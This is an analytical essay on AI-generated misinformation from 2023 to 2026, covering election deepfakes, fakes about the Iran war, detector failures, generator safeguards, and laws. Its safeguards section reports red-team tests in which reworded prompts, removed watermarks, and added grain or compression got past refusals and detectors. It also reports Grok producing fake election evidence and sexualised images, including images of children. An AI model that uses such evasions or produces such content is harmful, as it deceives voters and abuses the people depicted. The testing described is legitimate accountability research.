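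Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, applied the same idea to elections in September 2026. He told Axios that the main harm was that bad actors could dismiss something real, not that AI would fool people. This is hard to test with the election databases because a denial involves no synthetic file to count. Kapoor and Narayanan also regard the liar's dividend as a real danger, but leave it out of their argument about misinformation.

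### More fakes in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran. Two weeks later, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson and Cardia, 2026) reported that the Times had identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war. The fakes showed explosions in Tel Aviv, ruins on streets that had not been attacked, and protests by soldiers who did not exist.

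The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* summarises the investigation and adds other cases. Millions of people saw the fakes. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, pictures of a burning ship spread online, although the US said the carrier was undamaged. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda. Many looked like scenes from action films, whereas real combat footage tends to be dark and shot from a distance.

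Some fakes also got past professional editors. Der Spiegel removed several pictures that were very likely AI-generated from its coverage. The Iranian agency SalamPix had supplied them, and they reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. This is a more serious failure than a viral post, because readers rely on a news magazine to check its pictures.

The 2023 and 2026 articles measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI fakes went from "relatively few" to more than 110. In 2023, Hsu and Thompson reported what researchers had noticed, and gave special weight to whether a fake was convincing. In 2026, Thompson and Cardia counted distinct files that their newspaper had identified, including crude ones. That total depends on how hard people looked, and it is not a share of all the misleading material. The wars also differed, because in the later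 one Iran was fighting two much stronger militaries and had an obvious reason to invent victories.

A Brookings researcher came closer to a consistent measure by counting how many Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for one another's posts, mentioned AI. These made up 1.5 percent of all notes around the 2024 US election and 7 to 8 percent in early 2026. Users wrote more than 5,000 of them after the war began.

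A note can mention AI even when nobody used it. Some writers were probably dismissing genuine footage, so the count includes cases of the liar's dividend as well as fakes. The search terms were also broad and included "bot", a common insult for a suspicious account. Still, a roughly fivefold rise is large, and it fits what investigators noticed. According to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, misinformation early in the Israel-Hamas war relied more on old or miscaptioned footage, while in 2026 AI-generated material surged.

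People kept using older methods of deception. In 2023 Alex Mahadevan, who runs the media literacy programme MediaWise, told Hsu and Thompson that deceivers relied far more on footage from earlier wars and disasters than on realistic AI images. In 2026 people passed off footage from Ukraine, and even from video games, as the war in Iran. Brookings notes that posts about AI were still a small part of the disputed material on X. Users still earned money from viral posts there, and in the first days of a war people still wanted more information than reliable sources could supply.

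People also kept doubting real images as fakes became more common. A US attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than a hundred girls. AI-generated pictures of the victims circulated alongside authentic ones, and opposition media and accounts run by Iranians abroad dismissed verified images as fakes or old material. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that examines suspected fakes, told the Reuters Institute that these critics relied on aesthetic judgments, such as that the lighting was too good or that the scene looked like a performance. Before AI existed, people could have used the second argument to claim that a photograph was staged. But AI makes the accusation easier to believe, and disproving it takes time. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said that the fakes had not changed how his team investigates possible war crimes, but had slowed its work.

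### Overblown or early?

Kapoor and Narayanan make the best case that the fears were overblown. People look for information that fits what they already believe, so a false story mostly persuades those who agree with it. These readers are not very critical, so even a crude fake can convince them, while opponents will reject even a good one. More fakes add little because they compete for the same partisans' limited attention. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that people raised similar alarms over OpenAI's GPT-2 language model in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but the predicted flood of misinformation did not follow. Edited photographs had caused concern as early as 1912, when a bill in Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

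The record of 2024 supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but their argument is weaker when a fake doesn't need to change anyone's politics. Kramer's robocall to Democrats imitated the president's voice, which they trusted. They only had to accept a false idea about when to vote, not a hostile claim. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that listeners also had to believe the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. That is a fair point about this call, but it doesn't apply to every possible call.

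Others can argue that Etzioni and the watchdogs were right but early. Since 2023 the tools have improved greatly, campaigns have spent more than $137 million on AI adverts, and a large number of fakes have supported a government at war. *Generative Propaganda* explains that fear of lawsuits and scandal restrained consultants in 2024. This helps the case, since such fears would hardly trouble the Revolutionary Guards. However, the evidence is mostly about supply. The counts of more than 110 fakes and millions of views do not show how many people believed what they saw, and an attack advert with a known sponsor is not the covert deception that most of the warnings described.

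The two sides may be right about different situations. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument best fits polarised, close elections, where both parties already reach voters with plenty of material. At the start of a distant war, by contrast, few viewers have firm beliefs about whether a particular ship is on fire, and they have little reliable footage to check. Such footage became even scarcer in the Iran war because the satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks, as The Decoder reported. The Tehran Times, which has links to the Iranian state, published an AI-altered satellite picture of a supposedly destroyed American radar in Qatar, and the post got almost a million views.

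Alexios Mantzarlis, a veteran fact-checker, told the Reuters Institute that most people scroll past such images and keep a vague impression of them, even if they could recognise a fake by looking properly. If he is right, fakes can mislead people more easily in war news than in elections, though nobody has yet measured how long those impressions last.

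## Did detectors, platforms and laws keep up?

Most people won't examine a picture in their feed, so a fake can mislead them unless somebody else catches it first. Thompson's March 2023 article covered the possible defences in a few lines near the end. Social media companies had banned deceptive deepfakes, a Meta competition had produced a promising detector, and Congress had passed one modest law.

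### How detectors work and why they fail

A detector is software that estimates whether AI made a file. For *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?* in June 2023, Thompson and Tiffany Hsu tested five detectors on more than 100 AI images and real photographs. The detectors often caught fakes that might fool a person. According to the NZ Herald, which reprinted the article, they look for unusual pixel patterns that image generators tend to leave behind, including in sharpness and contrast. They do not analyze what the picture shows, and several judged an image of Elon Musk embracing a lifelike robot to be real.

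Detectors look for evidence in an image's pixels, so changing the pixels can destroy it. Every service wrongly judged an AI-generated "vintage" photograph of a yeti-like giant next to a couple to be real, but Hive got it right from a higher-resolution copy. Adding a little grain, nearly invisible to a viewer, made Hive and others mistake fakes for real photos. Someone could add grain on purpose to fool a detector, but that may not be necessary, because people who repost a picture often shrink, crop or resave it, which can make a viral copy harder to check than the original.

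The services also made mistakes with real photographs. Sensity labelled most of the AI images correctly but wrongly flagged many genuine ones. Illuminarty, whose makers wanted to avoid falsely accusing artists, cleared most real photographs but caught only about half of the AI images. A detector that needs less evidence to call something AI will usually catch more fakes but also flag more real pictures. In news, a false alarm can do more harm than a missed fake, because people can cite it as proof that genuine evidence is fake, as they did with the AI or Not screenshot in October 2023.

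Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* examined the same tool with 200 images, 100 real and 100 generated by Midjourney. AI or Not identified all the fakes in their original form. The investigators then compressed ten of them, and the tool labelled seven as real, including every photorealistic one. It also labelled six of 20 genuine photographs by entrants in a photography competition as fake, perhaps because they were unusually sharp and colourful. Ten compressed images is a small sample, but the result matches what Thompson and Hsu found.

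Audio detectors have a similar weakness. ElevenLabs released one for voices made with its own software, and it recognised the narration on the TikTok accounts that NewsGuard had identified. But it failed when the Times distorted the sound or added music, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported, and many TikTok videos have music.

### The 83 percent figure

Thompson wrote in March 2023 that a 2021 Meta competition had produced a tool that could spot deepfakes 83 percent of the time. The date is wrong, and the figure overstates the tool's accuracy. The contest ran from December 2019 to March 2020, and Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) appeared that June. The top model on the public test set, which entrants could use to check their progress during the contest, reached 82.56 percent. On 10,000 unseen clips, the winning model scored 65.18 percent. None of the 2,114 participants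 reached 70 percent, and guessing would have scored about 50.

These percentages also measure accuracy on real and fake clips together, so "could spot them 83 percent of the time" does not quite describe even the higher figure.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports how well detectors did on clips they had not seen in training. Half of these clips came from the internet, and half showed paid actors, like the training footage. The researchers scored each half separately with log loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that gives every clip a 50 percent chance of being fake scores about 0.69. The winning detector scored 0.198 on the actor clips and 0.661 on the internet clips, which is close to guessing.

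The winning model was more useful when it flagged only the clips it rated most likely to be fake. Its flags were 98 percent correct when it caught a tenth of the internet deepfakes, but only 54 percent correct when it caught nine-tenths of them. A detector like this can support an existing suspicion about a clip, but it is poor at searching through everything people upload.

Searching is harder still because real platforms contain a far higher share of genuine videos than the test did. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. Suppose a much better detector caught every fake and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of real videos. If one video in a million were a deepfake, the detector would find it but also flag about 10,000 real videos.

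The one-in-a-million figure may now be far too low. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If he is roughly right, false alarms would make up a much smaller share of the popular posts a detector flags. But "fake" can cover more than deepfakes, and popular posts are not a typical sample of uploads.

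### Detectors and people in 2025 and 2026

Thompson repeated the detector test on a larger scale in early 2026. *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* (Thompson, 2026) describes more than 1,000 tests of over a dozen tools. Many did well on some AI content, but according to the Oman Observer's *These tools can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, they were not accurate enough to give users complete confidence. The verdict in 2023 was much the same, but the generators had since improved enormously, so the detectors had improved too. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks newer kinds of fakes.

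False alarms are still common. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of five leading tools. On average, the tools mislabeled authentic images as AI-generated 13.33 percent of the time, and one did so 40 percent of the time.

Researchers are working on detecting deepfakes in degraded copies. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest with 337 participants in which the best methods combined several large models and trained them on deliberately damaged images. This addresses the weakness that grain and compression exposed in 2023, though Meta's earlier contest showed that success in a contest doesn't guarantee success on new fakes.

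Watermarks avoid some of the guesswork because the generator puts a mark in the file that software can find later. Google introduced an invisible watermark, SynthID, in 2023, and in October 2026 it opened a website where anyone can check images and videos for it. Novak (2026) noted in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises only material from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools. A picture with no detected mark may still come from another generator. The EBU, an association of European broadcasters, adds that heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID, and that it missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

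Novak also asked Google's Gemini chatbot about a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's own Gemini tools had generated the picture, but the chatbot replied that somebody had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men.

People cannot easily make up for these failures. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners judged a voice clone and the original to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. Biometric Update, a trade publication, summarises academic work on fakes in general as showing that people detect them only slightly better than chance. Training may help, as Pal (2026) reports in *What happens when AI detectors fail?* that people can become much better at identifying AI faces if they learn which patterns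 to look for. But a trained person still has to check for signs of a fake, and has little time to do so during a phone call.

### Safeguards in the tools

The companies that make generators could refuse to produce harmful fakes. ElevenLabs first limited voice cloning to paid accounts, which made users easier to identify but did not stop the fake Biden robocall a year later. The company told the Times that over 99 percent of its users were making "interesting, innovative, useful content". That may well be true, but one person misusing an account can reach thousands of people.

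Before the 2024 election, image generators were unreliable at refusing requests for election disinformation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tried 40 prompts on each of four generators and got election disinformation in 41 percent of the 160 tests. In October 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) tested OpenAI's new video app for NewsGuard with 20 false claims that had recently spread online. Sora made videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that had come from Russian influence operations. The two results don't establish a trend, because the tests used different prompts and different kinds of generator, and NewsGuard reworded a request up to twice when Sora refused it.

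NewsGuard left out claims about named public officials because Sora's rules barred such videos, but its analysts still produced figures resembling the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed a few days later, so OpenAI may have blocked it. The app's visible watermark was a weaker safeguard because a free online tool removed it in about four minutes. Three Sora videos of police supposedly pepper-spraying protesters gathered millions of views with the watermark still on them.

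*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a broader test that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections in writing, even under pressure. But every AI tool that the researchers asked for fake evidence produced some convincing fakes, such as a depiction of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box or a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

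Some refusals were easy to get around. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked "fictional," but a faster version removed the mark. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that most chatbots would not write 100 prompts for generating fake election evidence. Grok, from Musk's company xAI, wrote all 100.

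The researchers repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported real improvement at only one of the companies behind six image generators, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April. Both changes are clear steps backwards, but two tools are too few to support the headline's "more willing than ever". OpenAI's change shows that a company can make its generator refuse realistic election fakes.

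### Rules, labels and removals

Social media companies had rules against deceptive fakes before Thompson's first article. In March 2023, TikTok banned forgeries that misled people about events and caused significant harm, and YouTube banned misleadingly doctored content. In April, TikTok began requiring users to disclose realistic manipulated scenes and banned deepfakes of private individuals and young people.

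Platforms often acted after an outsider pointed out the fakes. TikTok removed several of the videos in the March article after the Times flagged them, and Twitter removed some too. In October, after NewsGuard's report, TikTok took down the fake Obama clip for lacking a label, and removed or stopped recommending several of the accounts. The platforms' rules were therefore enough to justify removing these videos once someone had reported them. TikTok said it used both technology and human moderators to find fakes, but would not explain how.

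David Rand, an MIT professor whom TikTok consulted on the wording of labels that users add themselves, told the Times that people who are trying to deceive will not label their own work. He expected automatic labelling to be more helpful, at least in the short term.

By the end of 2025, some platforms labeled AI videos automatically, with mixed results. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, a reprint of a December Times article, explains that Sora put invisible data in its files and that YouTube used that data to label videos as "altered or synthetic", but the Times found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube without the label. Editing or resharing a video can remove the data, and sometimes a label appears only after thousands or millions of people have watched.

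One TikTok video showed a woman telling a television reporter about selling her food stamps for cash. Both the woman and the interview were fake, but nearly two-thirds of more than 3,000 commenters responded as if they were real. Hundreds called her a criminal, while the government was considering cuts to the programme. The Times used AI to help classify the comments. They are better evidence of belief than a view count, but the share of all viewers who were fooled could be much lower, because people who believe a video may be more likely to comment angrily than those who recognise it as fake.

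The article also reports that Fox News treated a similar fake as real and later removed its story. Meta said it could not always label every AI video. Alon Yamin, whose company Copyleaks sells AI detection, argued that platforms had no financial incentive to restrict these videos while users kept clicking on them. Yamin benefits if platforms buy more detection, but his argument is plausible because a platform earns money from attention whether or not the video is real.

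### What the law covers

The 2019 federal law that Thompson cited required a report on foreign use of deepfakes, directed agencies to tell Congress if deepfakes targeted American elections, and created a prize for detection research. It did not prohibit anyone from making or posting a deepfake. Ravit Dotan had warned against waiting two years for laws. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, 26 months after the article and six months after the election that worried Dotan. The act does not deal with election deepfakes.

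The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts.

Thompson's March article did not discuss sexual deepfakes, although they were already a major use of the technology. In 2019, Deeptrace, now called Sensity, found that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic. Cheap tools probably matter more here than in politics, because a sexual fake can humiliate a classmate or colleague even if only a few people see it and all of them know it is fake.

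Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) estimated in January that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, out of about 4.4 million images in total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader definition and a slightly longer period, put the number of sexualised images at about three million, including roughly 23,000 of children. X first responded by limiting the feature to paying users, much as ElevenLabs had done three years earlier, and later restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

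The Take It Down Act would not have covered all of these images. It applies to nudity and sexual acts, so it may not cover a picture that puts somebody in a bikini. Its 48-hour rule also would not take effect for another four months.

The main American laws on election fakes are state laws. More than half of the states have passed one, usually banning deceptive fakes close to an election or requiring a disclosure. Courts have limited these laws. California passed two in 2024, after Christopher Kohls made a parody advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice and Musk shared it. Kohls sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both. One would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content, which conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. The other restricted the fakes themselves, which violated the First Amendment's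 protection of free speech. Narrower laws in other states may survive, but American courts strongly protect political speech, including parody.

Sexual fakes and fraud are easier to prosecute because the victim and the harm are clearer. Prosecutors have also acted against sites that use AI to mimic celebrities, according to CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*.

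Other laws require AI companies to mark what their tools make. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires large AI companies to embed data about a file's origin in the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. However, Norden told Hendrix that one company's tool does not have to be able to read another company's marks. Two months later, Ahmed found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots did not look for the marks.

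The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. It also requires people who publish deepfakes in a professional capacity to disclose them, with lighter rules for art and satire. Both duties were set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies with generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. Neither law will do much to stop a scammer who runs free software at home and leaves out the mark.
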